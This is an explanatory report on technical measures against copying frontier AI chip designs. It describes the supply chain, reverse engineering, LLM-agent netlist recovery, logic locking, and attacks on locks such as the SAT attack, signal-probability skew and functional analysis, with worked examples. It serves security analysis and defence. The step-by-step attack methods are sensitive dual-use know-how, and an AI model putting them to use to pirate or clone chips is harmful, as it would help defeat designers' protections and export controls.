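# Technical limits on any single party's access to frontier AI chip designs

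## What a chip design consists of and who holds each part

A frontier AI chip is a data-centre processor used to train the most capable AI models. One firm designs it, others supply the design software and some ready-made pieces of circuit, a foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs) makes the silicon, and further firms test and package it. Each of them handles some form of the design and could in principle copy what it handles. The United States has restricted exports of such chips since August 2022, according to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), and copying a design is one conceivable way around those restrictions.

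Engineers have proposed several technical measures to keep any single party from holding a complete, usable copy of a chip design. Logic locking adds circuitry that makes a chip compute correctly only after someone loads a secret key. Reconfigurable logic leaves parts of the circuit blank until after manufacture. In split fabrication, different foundries make different layers or pieces of the chip. Camouflaging makes gates or connections with different functions look alike under a microscope. How much protection these measures add depends on how much of the design each party can already see, and most parties see less than one might expect.

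### From specification to package

The Rubin GPU is the current accelerator from the American chip designer NVIDIA, which says systems containing it began to ship in volume in the third quarter (NVIDIA, 2026). It has two compute dies (a die is one piece of processed silicon), each about as large as a lithography machine can expose in one shot. The dies share a package with up to 288 gigabytes of stacked memory. NVIDIA puts the total at 336 billion transistors.

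A design like this starts as a specification of how many cores the chip will have, which number formats it will support, and how much memory bandwidth it will provide. Much of the specification is public, because the designer has to explain to programmers what they are buying. For example, Rubin is publicly known to have 224 "streaming multiprocessors" (its basic processing cores), 896 units for multiplying matrices, and memory that delivers up to 22 terabytes per second. Each matrix unit takes in twice as much data along one dimension as its predecessor did. The designs of the circuits that achieve this are not public.

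Engineers write those circuits as RTL (register-transfer level), the source code of a chip, which describes its behaviour in a hardware language. RTL has names, comments and a hierarchy of modules. A competent engineer can read it, change it and try out the change in simulation. A three-bit counter that adds one at every tick of the clock takes a single line:

count <= count + 1

A synthesis program then turns the RTL into a netlist, the list of the circuit's logic gates and the connections between them. If c0, c1 and c2 are the bits of the counter from lowest to highest, their next values are

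c0' = NOT c0
c1' = c1 XOR c0
c2' = c2 XOR (c1 AND c0)

The plus sign is gone. A reader will still recognise the counter when it has three bits and sensible names, but will struggle to recognise what a circuit does when it has a million gates that software has optimised together and arbitrary labels in place of the names.

The layout comes next, and is a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. Software places each gate and routes the wires, following the foundry's process design kit (PDK), a package of drawing rules and component models for one manufacturing process. The transistors are in the front-end layers at the bottom, and the metal wiring is in the back-end layers above them. The designer sends the layout to the foundry as a GDSII or OASIS file. Engineers at the foundry distort the shapes slightly so that they will print correctly, then write the result onto masks, the stencils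 through which light transfers each layer's pattern to the silicon.

After fabrication, a test firm checks the dies and a packager mounts the good ones. This is delicate work in an accelerator, where the compute dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slab with very fine wiring. The interposer sits on a substrate that connects everything to the circuit board.

### Working backwards

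Some steps are much easier to reverse than others. The foundry doesn't need to reconstruct the layout from the masks because it holds both. Recovering the netlist from the layout is almost routine for anyone with the PDK. Designers do it themselves before they send a layout out, extracting the circuit and comparing it with the intended netlist. It is safest to assume that anyone who holds the full layout also holds the netlist.

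Starting from a finished chip is much harder. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) review 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering in *SoK* and divide the work into five stages: preparing the sample, imaging it, stitching and stacking the images, identifying the wires and transistors in them, and extracting the netlist. The process generally destroys the chip, and the preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars. They also find a widening gap between the chips that academics study and those made with foundries' current processes. Some of that gap may reflect unpublished work rather than a lack of ability, since the main practitioners are government agencies, defence contractors and specialised firms.

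The step from netlist back to RTL has changed most recently. *RTLREX* (2026) explains that this step is difficult because synthesis preserves what a circuit does but obscures the arithmetic and control structure its designers intended. The original text can't be recovered even in principle, because many different pieces of RTL describe the same function. But an attacker rarely needs the original text, only an equivalent that a person can follow.

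*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) describes a system that produces such equivalents for small circuits. It cuts a netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic that determines the next state of a group of related registers, and gives each piece to a language-model agent to rewrite. A formal checker then either proves that the rewrite behaves exactly like the gates or returns a counterexample. A gate-by-gate transcription would also pass that test, so the researchers counted a recovery only if it also eliminated more than 60% of the Boolean operators. The system succeeded on 17 of 21 combinations of model and circuit, compared with 6 when the model received the whole netlist in one prompt. With a cheap model, the median cost was below a dollar.

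The largest circuit recovered was a subset of Intel's 80386 processor with 20,794 gates, which an earlier version of the system recovered in one of two runs. At roughly four transistors per gate, that is about 83,000 transistors, and Rubin has about four million times as many. This ratio probably overstates how hard Rubin would be to recover. Rubin contains 224 copies of the same core, so an attacker would need to understand only one of them, and much of the rest is on-chip memory, which is bulky and repetitive. The method also already works piece by piece, although the final proof over the whole design limits how large a circuit it can handle. The gap is still large, but it would be unwise to count on the netlist staying unreadable for the working life of a design.

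### Who sees what

NVIDIA describes its manufacturing strategy as "fabless": it owns no factories and hires suppliers for every phase of production. It holds the specification, the RTL, the netlist, the layout, the test programs and the source code of its software. It does not hold the manufacturing recipe. Foundries make its wafers using "their fabrication equipment and techniques", according to its annual report. The PDK specifies which shapes a designer may draw and how the resulting transistors will behave, but not the temperatures, gas mixtures and etching times that produce them. Foundries guard these closely, even from the companies that build their machines. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Zero-Trust Data Sharing Architectures Redefining Chip Manufacturing*, the head of the data firm yieldWerx says that the most powerful equipment makers typically get little or no access to a fab's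 information, above all for the machines that deposit and etch material.

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market for chip design software, but their programs normally run on the designer's own computers, so they learn about a chip mainly when a customer asks for help with it. They can collaborate more closely with designers on methods than on particular chips. For example, NVIDIA's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) describes more than four years of joint work with Synopsys, the foundry TSMC and the lithography company ASML on a software library that speeds up the calculation of mask shapes.

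Licensed parts create small gaps in the designer's own knowledge. Some licensors deliver a block of circuitry as finished layout or encrypted code, so even the chip's designer never reads its RTL. The licensor knows its own block but little of what surrounds it. NVIDIA reports that it licenses technology from third parties but does not list it chip by chip. The closest available example is Rubin's companion processor, Vera, whose 88 cores are NVIDIA's own design on the architecture of the British company Arm, as Wccftech reported. But the licensed part there is mainly a specification of the instructions the cores run, rather than a circuit.

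NVIDIA buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and has announced a multiyear technology partnership with SK Hynix. Memory used to be the most standard part of the package, but it is becoming less so. Before Rubin launched, TechSpot's *Next-gen Nvidia Rubin prototypes begin testing with leap to chiplet design* reported that its memory stacks would have customised base dies. The base die is the bottom layer of a stack, through which the stack communicates with the processor. A supplier of such a part would presumably learn something about the GPU's memory interface but nothing about its compute dies.

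TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes the Vera Rubin chips on its 5- and 3-nanometre processes and supplies CoWoS, the packaging technology that joins dies and memory. It has the full layout, the masks, the process recipe and much of the packaging know-how. It also has most of the layouts of NVIDIA's competitors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* estimates that TSMC manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC does not get the RTL, the simulation environment in which engineers tested the design, or the software's source code. The source code is a significant omission because more than half of NVIDIA's engineers work on software.

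Companies further along the supply chain know less about the design. King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), a Taiwanese test company, handles nearly all of NVIDIA's chip testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. The packagers Amkor and SPIL work on the interposers and the assembly. SPIL's new lines for NVIDIA will cover the solder contacts, interposer wafers, assembly and testing, according to Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (2026). Substrate makers such as Ibiden, Unimicron and Kinsus know where each signal leaves the package, and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn build boards and racks around the finished part.

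Besides the physical dies, a test firm holds test patterns, which specify the inputs to apply and the outputs a working chip should return. Equipment makers have started to limit what the test firm can see. A manager at Teradyne, which builds test machines, told Semiconductor Engineering that customers can now encrypt the data passing between a test program and the model that analyses the results, using keys that neither Teradyne nor the packaging firm holds. This hides the analysis, but the chip must still receive the test patterns.

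Buyers get working chips, documentation and compiled software, but no design files. Fubon Research, cited by Tom's Hardware, projected that NVIDIA would supply them with 8.2 million data-centre GPUs in 2026.

The ordinary division of labour already prevents any one company in the chain from holding everything, without any special technology. But TSMC has the layout, and the safeguards against its misuse there are law and commercial interest. NVIDIA relies mainly on patents, trademarks, trade secrets, nondisclosure agreements and licences to protect its designs, and it warns investors that weaker laws in some of the countries where its products are made or sold increase the risk of piracy. A nondisclosure agreement deters a supplier that wants to stay in business, but it does much less to stop a government that takes control of the supplier or an employee who has a copy of the file.

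### Understanding, overproducing, reproducing

"Stealing a chip design" can mean at least three things, and they require different loot.

Someone may want to understand the design in order to build a competing one, look for security holes or plant a hidden change, though understanding it is not enough to produce chips. RTL is the most useful form for this purpose. A netlist is a poor substitute, though it is getting better, and masks are almost useless until someone has reverse-engineered them.

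Overproduction, by contrast, doesn't require understanding the design. The foundry makes more chips than the designer ordered and keeps or sells the surplus. TSMC already has the masks and the recipe, but running extra wafers would give it only dies. It would still need stacked memory, which NVIDIA buys from other companies, substrates, which are in short supply, and someone to test the result. Software would be less of an obstacle than it seems, because NVIDIA distributes its drivers and libraries to customers in compiled form. An exact copy of the chip should in principle run them, unless the designer has built in a check that distinguishes surplus chips from ordered ones.

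The remaining aim is to reproduce the chip at a different foundry. This would matter most to a country cut off from buying accelerators, but the layout is of limited use for it because it was drawn to fit TSMC's PDK. Another foundry's transistors have different dimensions and its rules forbid some of the shapes, so the copier would have to go back to the netlist and redo the physical design for the new process. A netlist is enough for cloning in principle, as Efe and colleagues point out, but slower transistors would upset the timing that the original engineers had tuned, and repairing it takes some understanding of what the circuit does. The copier would also need a factory good enough to make the result worth having.

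The same protective measure can therefore work against one aim and be irrelevant to another. A lock that stops surplus chips from working protects against overproduction even if everyone can read the circuit around it. Hiding the function of a few gates does little to stop a foundry that only wants to make extra chips.

### Attackers, measures and Kerckhoffs's principle

The supply chain creates four attacker positions. The foundry has the layout, and therefore the netlist, and can manufacture the chips. The test or packaging firm has untested dies and test patterns, and may handle the chips around the time of activation, when someone loads the key. The buyer has working chips in any number and can do anything to them, including grinding them down layer by layer. The insider is an employee or contractor of the designer, or someone who has taken over such a person's account, and may also be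 able to reach the RTL and the keys.

Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu (2019), in *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property*, sorted the main measures by the attacker each is meant to stop. The table below adapts theirs. Reconfigurable logic has no separate row because they count look-up tables, small memories that stand in for gates, as one way of building a lock. The last column is added here, based on their description of the assumptions behind each measure. All three measures assume that the design house is trustworthy.

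| Measure | Foundry making the transistors | Foundry making the wiring | Test firm | Buyer | Insider at the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic locking | yes | yes | yes | yes | assumed trustworthy |
| Camouflaging | no, except in two proposals | no, except in one proposal | no, except in one proposal | yes | assumed trustworthy |
| Split fabrication | yes | no, except in one proposal | no | no, except in two proposals | assumed trustworthy |

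A "yes" here means only that a measure was intended to work, and the same paper largely describes measures that failed. In 2015 one attack undermined every locking scheme then known, and related attacks deciphered camouflaged circuits with up to 256 disguised gates. Another group identified disguised gates from the test patterns alone, without a working chip, which is why the test firm gets a "no" in that row.

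Some of the assumptions behind the rows also fit frontier AI chips better than others. Ordinary camouflaging requires complete trust in the foundry, since the foundry has to know which gate it is making. The basic form of split fabrication assumes that the attacker cannot obtain a finished chip, either because the buyers are trustworthy or because the chip has never been made before. That is reasonable for a part that a defence ministry orders in small numbers. But frontier AI chips sell in the millions, and NVIDIA itself expects them to turn up on the grey market, so the assumption holds for their first production run at best.

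All three sets of assumptions include that the attacker knows which scheme the designer used, and Knechtel and colleagues state this each time. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a scheme should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. It is named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. The principle is practical because methods leak through patents, papers and former employees and are slow to replace, while a key is short and easy to change.

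Logic locking fits the principle most naturally because its key is a string of bits that the foundry never receives. In camouflaging, the secret is what each disguised gate does, and in split fabrication it is the missing wires. Both of these secrets are part of the layout, so they are not keys in quite the same sense, and a designer can replace a leaked one only by paying for new masks.

By this standard, the foundry's lack of RTL is weak protection, because it relies on netlists being hard to read rather than on a secret key. When Efe and colleagues tested their agents against defences, rearranging the gates without changing their function did not prevent the agents from recovering the original design, but unknown keys and hidden gate functions did. However, their attacker had no oracle (a working, activated chip that someone can feed with inputs), so it could not confirm a guessed key.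 A foundry can get an oracle for a commercial accelerator by buying the chip.

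## Logic locking and the search for its key

A foundry ordinarily needs the whole layout to make a chip, but it doesn't need to know what the chip's memory cells will contain in use. In logic locking, the designer makes part of the circuit depend on the contents of a small memory, sends the layout out for manufacture, and fills the memory after the chips come back. The idea dates from 2008, when Roy, Koushanfar and Markov published a scheme called EPIC ("Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits").

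### Key gates and activation

The usual key gate is an XOR gate inserted into an existing wire. One input takes the wire's original signal, and the other takes a key bit. The gate passes the signal unchanged if the key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. An XNOR gate does the opposite. If a designer used XOR gates wherever the correct bit was 0 and XNOR gates wherever it was 1, anyone with the netlist could read the key from the gate types. *Exploiting the Lock* (Reimann, Variyar and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual precaution, which is to put inverters after some of the key gates. An attacker then has to guess which inverters belong to the lock and which to the original design.

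The three-bit counter from the previous section makes a small example. Its lowest bit changes at every tick of the clock, so c0' = NOT c0. A locked version is

c0' = c0 XOR k

The correct key is 1, and the key gate has replaced the inverter. Someone reading the locked netlist can't tell whether the original had an inverter or a plain wire at that point. With the wrong key, the counter stays at 0 if it starts at 0 and counts in twos if it starts at 1.

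Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, describe how a chip is locked and activated. The designer first synthesises the RTL into a netlist. A locking program inserts the key gates and returns a locked netlist and a key, and a second round of synthesis blends these gates into the original ones. The designer keeps the key. Everyone downstream works from the locked netlist, in which the key inputs are ordinary wires leading from a memory such as flash or a bank of fuses. The foundry makes the chip with this memory blank. The test firm doesn't need the key because production tests look for physical defects such as broken wires, most of which show up whatever the key bits are. When the finished chips come back, the designer writes the key into each one to activate it.

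A surplus chip that is never activated produces incorrect output. But all chips from one set of masks need the same bits at their key gates, so a single leak of those bits could unlock every surplus chip the foundry has made. EPIC is designed to prevent this by combining a master key with a random key for each chip, which lets the owner control how many chips work (Pearce, 2026, *Reverse Engineering, Overbuilding, and Logic Locking*). This protects the delivery of the key, but it does not help if an attacker computes the underlying bits and makes new masks without the activation circuitry.

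### The MiG-V processor

At least one company has built a commercial processor with logic locking. In May 2020 HENSOLDT Cyber (2020), a German security firm, announced the MiG-V, a processor for connected devices that it makes on a 55-nanometre process. The core is a modified version of Ariane, an open-source design from ETH Zurich. The lock was meant to stop an outside design house or foundry from understanding the circuit well enough to plant a hidden malicious change. Secrecy was not the main aim, since anyone can download Ariane.

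Sisejkovic and colleagues, writing for Hensoldt Cyber, call the MiG-V the "first fully logic-locked commercial processor". But according to Reimann and colleagues, the company locked only eleven modules that it considered critical to security, including the instruction decoders, the arithmetic unit and the branch predictor, and left the rest unlocked to save area and preserve speed. The 1,024-bit key is stored in flash memory, and a boot program copies it into registers whenever the board restarts.

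Reimann and colleagues flipped the 1,024 bits of the locking key one at a time and ran four cryptographic programs. In 44% of cases they could no longer connect to the board, and 87 of the flips changed what the programs printed. One flip made the processor swap a pair of AND and OR instructions. The processor still booted normally, but when the ChaCha cipher encrypted a message of all zeros, its output revealed the entire encryption key. An owner must therefore prevent others from changing the locking key as well as from reading it.

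The high failure rate is both useful to the lock's designer and a weakness in the lock. It is useful because a pirate with even one wrong key bit will often have a chip that doesn't work.

### The SAT attack

A 64-bit key has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, so an attacker trying them one by one at a billion per second would need up to 585 years. *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms* (Subramanyan, Ray and Malik, 2015) introduced a way to rule out many wrong keys at once. The method uses a SAT solver, a program that either finds values for a logical formula's variables that make it true or proves that there are none. Solvers can take exponentially long in the worst case, but they solve many formulas from real circuits quickly.

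The attacker needs the locked netlist and a working chip to serve as the oracle. The basic method applies to combinational logic, meaning gates whose outputs depend only on their present inputs. Processors also have registers, which carry values from one clock tick to the next. Attackers reach these through the scan chain, a test feature that links the registers so a tester can load any values into them and read out the results. If the scan chain is open, an attacker can evaluate each block of logic separately (*InterLock*, 2020).

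F(X) is the working chip's output on input X, and L(X, K) is the locked netlist's output on input X with key K. The attack runs as follows.

1. The solver looks for an input X and two keys A and B such that L(X, A) ≠ L(X, B). Both keys must agree with every answer the chip has given so far.
2. The attacker feeds X to the working chip and records F(X).
3. The attacker adds the condition L(X, K) = F(X) to the formula. This discards every key that gives the wrong output on X, including at least one of A and B.
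4. The attacker repeats these steps until the solver proves that no such input is left, and then takes any key that meets all the conditions.

*Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, 2021) proves that that key always works. The true key meets every condition, so it is always among the surviving keys. Once no input can distinguish the surviving keys from one another, they all behave like the true key.

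Take a circuit with three inputs and two key bits:

y = ((a AND b) XOR k1) OR (c XOR k2)

The correct key is 00. The attacker doesn't know this, but can work out what the circuit would output with each key. Suppose the solver first finds the input abc = 110, for which keys 00 and 10 give different outputs, and then the input 000, for which keys 00 and 01 give different outputs.

| Key (k1 k2) | Output on 110 | Output on 000 |
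|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Working chip | 1 | 0 |

The chip returns 1 for the input 110, which rules out key 10. It returns 0 for 000, which rules out 01 and 11. Only 00 is left, so the solver can find no further disagreement and the attack ends after two queries. Querying 000 first would have ended it after one, because that answer rules out all three wrong keys. An OR gate outputs 0 only if both of its inputs are 0, so the answer fixes both k1 and k2.

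Subramanyan and colleagues tried the attack on 441 circuits locked with six published schemes and recovered the key for 418, or 95%. All six schemes were vulnerable. A companion algorithm could recover some of the key bits even where the full attack failed. In a blog post, *HOST 2015 paper and code online*, Subramanyan released the tool and reported that the attack worked even when the locking circuitry added up to 50% to a circuit's area.

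Longer keys don't slow the SAT attack much. Zhong and Guin (2022), in *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, locked nine parts of standard benchmark circuits, adding one key gate at a time. The number of queries grew roughly linearly with key length, and sometimes fell, whereas it would have doubled with every extra bit if each query removed a fixed number of keys. One circuit took 138 rounds to break with a 76-bit key and 98 with a 77-bit key. As in the example above, some answers split the circuit into independent halves, and adding a gate can lead the solver to one of these answers sooner. In one of the paper's four-bit examples, the first answer removed 2 of the 15 wrong keys and the second removed the other 13.

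Multipliers are harder to attack, which is relevant because an AI accelerator is full of them. Zhong and Guin locked the largest part of a benchmark multiplier that Subramanyan and colleagues had left out because it is hard for solvers. With a 55-bit key, the attack needed only 45 queries but took almost twenty minutes. Finding all 45 inputs took 57 seconds, and about 95% of the total time went on the final proof that no distinguishing input remained. An attacker who skipped the proof and tested the candidate key on a large sample of inputs would probably have accepted it after a minute.

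### Removing one key at a time

The attack is fast because each answer rules out many keys. Designers responded with locks that use point functions, circuits that output 1 for a single input and 0 for all others, so that each answer rules out almost no keys.

*SARLock*, by Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues, describes a lock that compares the chip's input with the key and flips the output if they match, unless the key is correct. Each wrong key therefore gives a wrong output for exactly one input, which is different for each key. With two-bit inputs and a correct key of 10, key 00 fails only on input 00, key 01 only on 01, and key 11 only on 11. A query on input 00 therefore rules out only key 00.

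The SAT attack still works against such a lock, but it is no longer better than guessing. Knechtel and colleagues note that finding a k-bit key takes 2^k − 1 queries in the worst case. A 64-bit key would take about 1.8 × 10^19.

*Mitigating SAT Attack on Logic Locking* (Xie and Srivastava, 2016) introduced Anti-SAT, which gets a similar result without comparing the key to a fixed value. In its simplest form, the key has two halves, P and Q, each as long as the input X. One block computes X XOR P bit by bit and outputs 1 only if all the resulting bits are 1. A second block does the same with Q but inverts its output. The lock flips a signal in the main circuit when both blocks output 1. If P and Q are equal, the blocks always output opposite values, so the signal never flips and the chip works. If they differ, the signal flips on exactly one input, the one whose bits are all the opposite of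 P's. With n-bit inputs, the attacker needs on the order of 2^n queries, and Xie and Srivastava proved that the number grows exponentially with the key's length.

That proof holds for an attacker who runs the standard attack on the whole key at once. Zhong and Guin show that a single query reveals the key if the attacker knows which key bits belong to P and sets them to arbitrary constants. The solver can then find a disagreement on only one input, the opposite of P. The working chip shows no error there, so the second block must be outputting 0, which happens only if Q equals P. If the attacker fixes Q instead of P, the search stays exponential.

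Identifying P relies on the structure of the netlist, and other structural attacks find the locking block and remove or bypass it. But point-function locks also have a problem that hiding this structure completely would not solve.

### Queries against errors

Suppose a foundry makes surplus chips with a 64-bit SARLock block and loads them with a random key. SARLock makes the correct key very hard to find, but it does little to prevent the chips from being used without it, because each chip gives a wrong output on only one input in 1.8 × 10^19. If the locked block handled a billion random inputs per second, it would make a mistake about once in 585 years.

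Liu and colleagues put this trade-off in mathematical form. Imagine a grid with a row for every input and a column for every wrong key, and put a cross wherever the key gives the wrong output on that input. The share of crosses in a column is that key's error rate, which measures how badly a pirated chip would malfunction. The share of crosses in a row is the proportion of wrong keys that a query on that input would eliminate. Averaged over all columns or over all rows, the result is the same number, e, because both averages equal the share of crosses in the whole grid. An average query therefore removes at most a fraction e of the wrong keys, and

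expected number of queries ≥ 1/e

In the two-bit example, the three wrong keys fail on 6, 4 and 4 of the eight inputs, so e = 14/24, or 7/12, and the bound is about 1.7 queries. The attack took two. For 64-bit SARLock, e is 2^−64 and the bound is 2^64 queries.

Liu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that applies to every locking scheme, but the inequality covers only one direction. It means that a lock that causes few errors will need many queries. It does not rule out a lock that causes many errors and needs many queries as well. A standard argument from learning theory closes most of this gap. Consider a wrong key that fails on at least a fraction ε of all inputs. The chance that it survives q random queries is at most (1 − ε)^q. There are 2^k possible keys, so the chance that any key this bad survives is less than δ once

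q ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a 64-bit key, an ε of 1% and a δ of one in a million, q is about 5,800. For a 1,024-bit key like the MiG-V's, it is about 72,000. After that many random queries, any key that fits all the answers will almost certainly be right on more than 99% of inputs. So a designer cannot build a lock that both forces an attacker to make an astronomical number of queries and produces frequent errors for every wrong key.

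The attacker still has to find a key that fits the answers, and this argument does not show that a solver can do so quickly. Some designers have therefore tried to slow each step of the solver's computation, for example by adding blocks of the AES cipher to the circuit. Liu and colleagues say that such additions usually take up too much area to be practical. A question for provable schemes is whether cryptography can guarantee the difficulty in less area.

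Approximate attacks exploit the other side of the trade-off. AppSAT looks for what *K-Gate Lock* (2025) calls a "probably-approximate-correct key". It runs the ordinary attack but stops once its candidate key's error rate falls below a target. Designers had combined SARLock with an older scheme whose wrong keys cause frequent errors, hoping to gain the strengths of both. AppSAT quickly settles the older scheme's bits because mistakes there are easy to find. It leaves the SARLock bits unresolved, but the resulting key is wrong on almost no inputs.

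Another attack, Double DIP, uses only queries that each eliminate at least two wrong keys. No query does this against SARLock alone, so the attack works on the other lock and stops when only SARLock remains.

Stripped-functionality logic locking lets the designer trade the error rate under a wrong key against the number of queries an attack needs. The designer selects c protected input patterns, each specifying k bits. With a wrong key, the chip gives wrong outputs on a fraction c/2^k of inputs, and the chance that the attack succeeds within q queries is about q × c/2^k. With 4,096 patterns of 32 bits each, a wrong key causes an error on about one in a million inputs, and the attacker needs about a million queries. Doubling the number of patterns doubles the error rate and halves the number of queries needed.

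Liu and colleagues simulated a 32-bit 80386 processor with a locked multiplier, ran nine general programs and five image-recognition tasks on it, and found no setting that was good enough. Any lock that visibly reduced accuracy on the most error-tolerant tasks could withstand no more than roughly 1,000 queries, which an attacker can complete within minutes. The problem is worse for AI accelerators. Neural networks tolerate small arithmetic errors, so a lock has to corrupt an AI chip more heavily than an ordinary processor to make it useless, and heavier corruption makes the key easier to find.

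Strong Anti-SAT, a proposed solution, concentrates the errors on a small number of inputs that matter to the software. Each wrong key fails on at least one of these critical inputs, so programs break even though the average error rate stays tiny. If m of the 2^n inputs are critical, the expected number of queries is (2^n + m)/2, assuming that the solver picks its inputs at random. An attacker who could guess which inputs are critical, perhaps by profiling the same software, would need only m queries to eliminate every wrong key. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests that the designer should expect such an attacker.

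More recent work tries to defeat the solver by making the locked circuit's behavior change over time. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (Tambe, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) studies a lock that scrambles signals with a stream of bits that changes at every clock tick. A wrong key corrupts about half of the output bits, and the standard attack no longer applies because the same input can produce different outputs at different times. A modified attack still found the 128-bit key quickly in circuits that exposed many bits of the stream per tick, but it timed out when the researchers limited the exposure to seven distinct bits. The tests covered three small benchmark circuits, and a timeout with today's solvers is weaker evidence than a proof that the problem is hard.

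### When there is no working chip

Without an oracle, the solver can still find inputs on which two keys disagree, but the attacker cannot tell which key is right and so cannot rule any out. Approximate attacks also fail, because they need correct outputs to compare against.

An attacker's chance of having an oracle depends on how the chip reaches its users. Sisejkovic and colleagues expect attackers to have one when a chip goes through several high-volume production runs, and to lack one when it is a low-volume part for a high-security use. NVIDIA's accelerators are high-volume chips. A foundry that has no oracle at first can keep the layout and wait for the chip to go on sale.

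A company that designs an accelerator only for its own data centres is in a better position, even if it makes many of them, because it can activate the chips itself, keep them in its own buildings and destroy them when they wear out. Renting out computing time on them would give customers something less useful than an oracle, since customers could run programs but could not load arbitrary values into the registers through the scan chain. The risk would come from people who handle the chips after activation, including any outside firm that runs a final test with the key loaded, because one stolen chip would be enough for an attack.

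A chip on open sale can also be a poor oracle if its designer disables the scan chain before shipping. The attacker then has to reason about long sequences of inputs through the pins, which is much harder. Designers have proposed locks for the scan chain itself, but Zhong and Guin list published attacks on these and on each of the six other families of locks that researchers developed in response to the SAT attack.

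An attacker without a working chip may still have a substitute. Sisejkovic and colleagues suggest comparing the locked design with a database of known ones and using the closest match as the oracle. For the MiG-V, the obvious match is Ariane, which is free to download. For a new accelerator, it might be the previous generation, whose chips are on sale and whose layout the same foundry may well have. For some blocks, an attacker hardly needs a match. Anyone who knows a locked multiplier's number format and rounding rules, for example, can calculate its correct outputs. A lock therefore hides more when it covers scheduling or memory control, where the designer decides what the correct behaviour is.

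Attackers can also look for traces that the lock leaves in the netlist, which requires no correct outputs, or physically extract the stored key from a chip. Sisejkovic and colleagues tabulate 16 locking schemes published from 2008 to 2018. Attackers with an oracle can break 13 of them, and attackers without one can break 12, although a few of these results are theoretical. Keeping the chip in-house defeats the SAT attack, but attackers could still have broken most of these locks.

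## Defeating a lock through its structure or its stored key

A lock that withstands the SAT attack still consists of gates in the netlist, which the foundry has. An attacker who can identify those gates may be able to remove them without finding the key. The key must also be stored in every working chip, where people with the right equipment can read it.

### Cutting out the lock

The property that protects Anti-SAT from the SAT attack also makes the lock easier to find. With 32-bit inputs, the first of its two blocks outputs 1 on only one input in 4.3 billion, and the second outputs 0 just as rarely. Few ordinary wires are that skewed, so an attacker can estimate how often each wire carries a 1 and look for an AND gate with one input that is almost always 0 and another that is almost always 1. *GNNUnlock* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the signal probability skew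 attack. That gate combines the two blocks and triggers the lock's errors, so tying its output permanently to 0 disables the lock. The designer can't easily remove the skew, because the SAT attack is slow only if the errors are rare.

A strong cipher doesn't protect a circuit if an attacker can easily find the lock and bypass it. Tambe and colleagues bypassed an earlier version of their own stream-cipher lock, which scrambled only the circuit's final outputs, by reading the wires just before the scrambling gates. In 200 random tests on the largest circuit, every output they read this way was correct, although every locked output was wrong.

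The researchers then moved the scrambling gates inside the circuit, so that errors from one gate pass through others. Reading each wire separately now gave wrong results in 99 of 100 tests. But an attacker who knew where the gates were could correct the first wire, use it to recalculate the next, and so on until the whole circuit worked. The largest circuit has about 10^45 possible sets of gate positions, but the researchers concede that anyone who reruns their placement procedure on the netlist will find the right set with little computation.

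### Removing part of the real function

Stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL) is meant to make removing the lock useless. The designer changes the circuit so that it gives wrong outputs for protected inputs, then adds a restore unit that corrects them if the key is right. If an attacker cuts out the restore unit, the chip still gives wrong outputs for those inputs.

Sirone and Subramanyan (2018), in *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking*, illustrate this with a four-input circuit:

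y = (a AND b) OR (b AND c) OR (c AND a) OR d

The designer chooses 1001 as both the protected input and the key. An added gate flips the output when the input abcd is 1001. The restore unit flips the output again when the input matches the key.

| Input abcd | Original circuit | Restore unit removed | Key 1001 | Key 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any other | correct | correct | correct | correct |

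This version, TTLock, protects only one input pattern. As with SARLock, the errors would probably be too rare to stop a pirate from selling chips without the restore unit. SFLL-HD protects every pattern that differs from the key in exactly h positions, where h is a chosen Hamming distance. With a 64-bit key and h = 32, that is about 10% of all patterns.

Both versions have the same weakness. The gate that detects protected inputs contains the key, even though the restore unit doesn't, because the designer has to wire the pattern into that gate. Changing the key from 1001 to 1111 would require a different gate.

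Sirone and Subramanyan's functional analysis attacks, or FALL, look for this gate. The attacker first traces the key inputs to the comparators in the restore unit, which shows which circuit inputs the lock protects. The next step is to search the rest of the netlist for a gate that depends on those inputs and behaves like a detector. In the example, the detector computes

a AND (NOT b) AND (NOT c) AND d

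Changing a or d from 0 to 1 can only turn this gate on, and changing b or c from 0 to 1 can only turn it off. A solver can check the direction for each input. Writing 1 for "on" and 0 for "off" in the order a, b, c, d gives the key, 1001.

SFLL-HD needs a different test. Its detector triggers on any input that differs from the key in h positions. If two such inputs differ from each other in 2h positions, they must match the key wherever they agree, because any position where both differed from the key would reduce the distance between them to less than 2h. For example, with the key 1001 and h = 1, the inputs 0001 and 1101 both trigger the detector. They agree in their last two positions, so the key ends in 01. The inputs 1011 and 1000 also trigger it and agree in their first two positions, so the key begins with 10.

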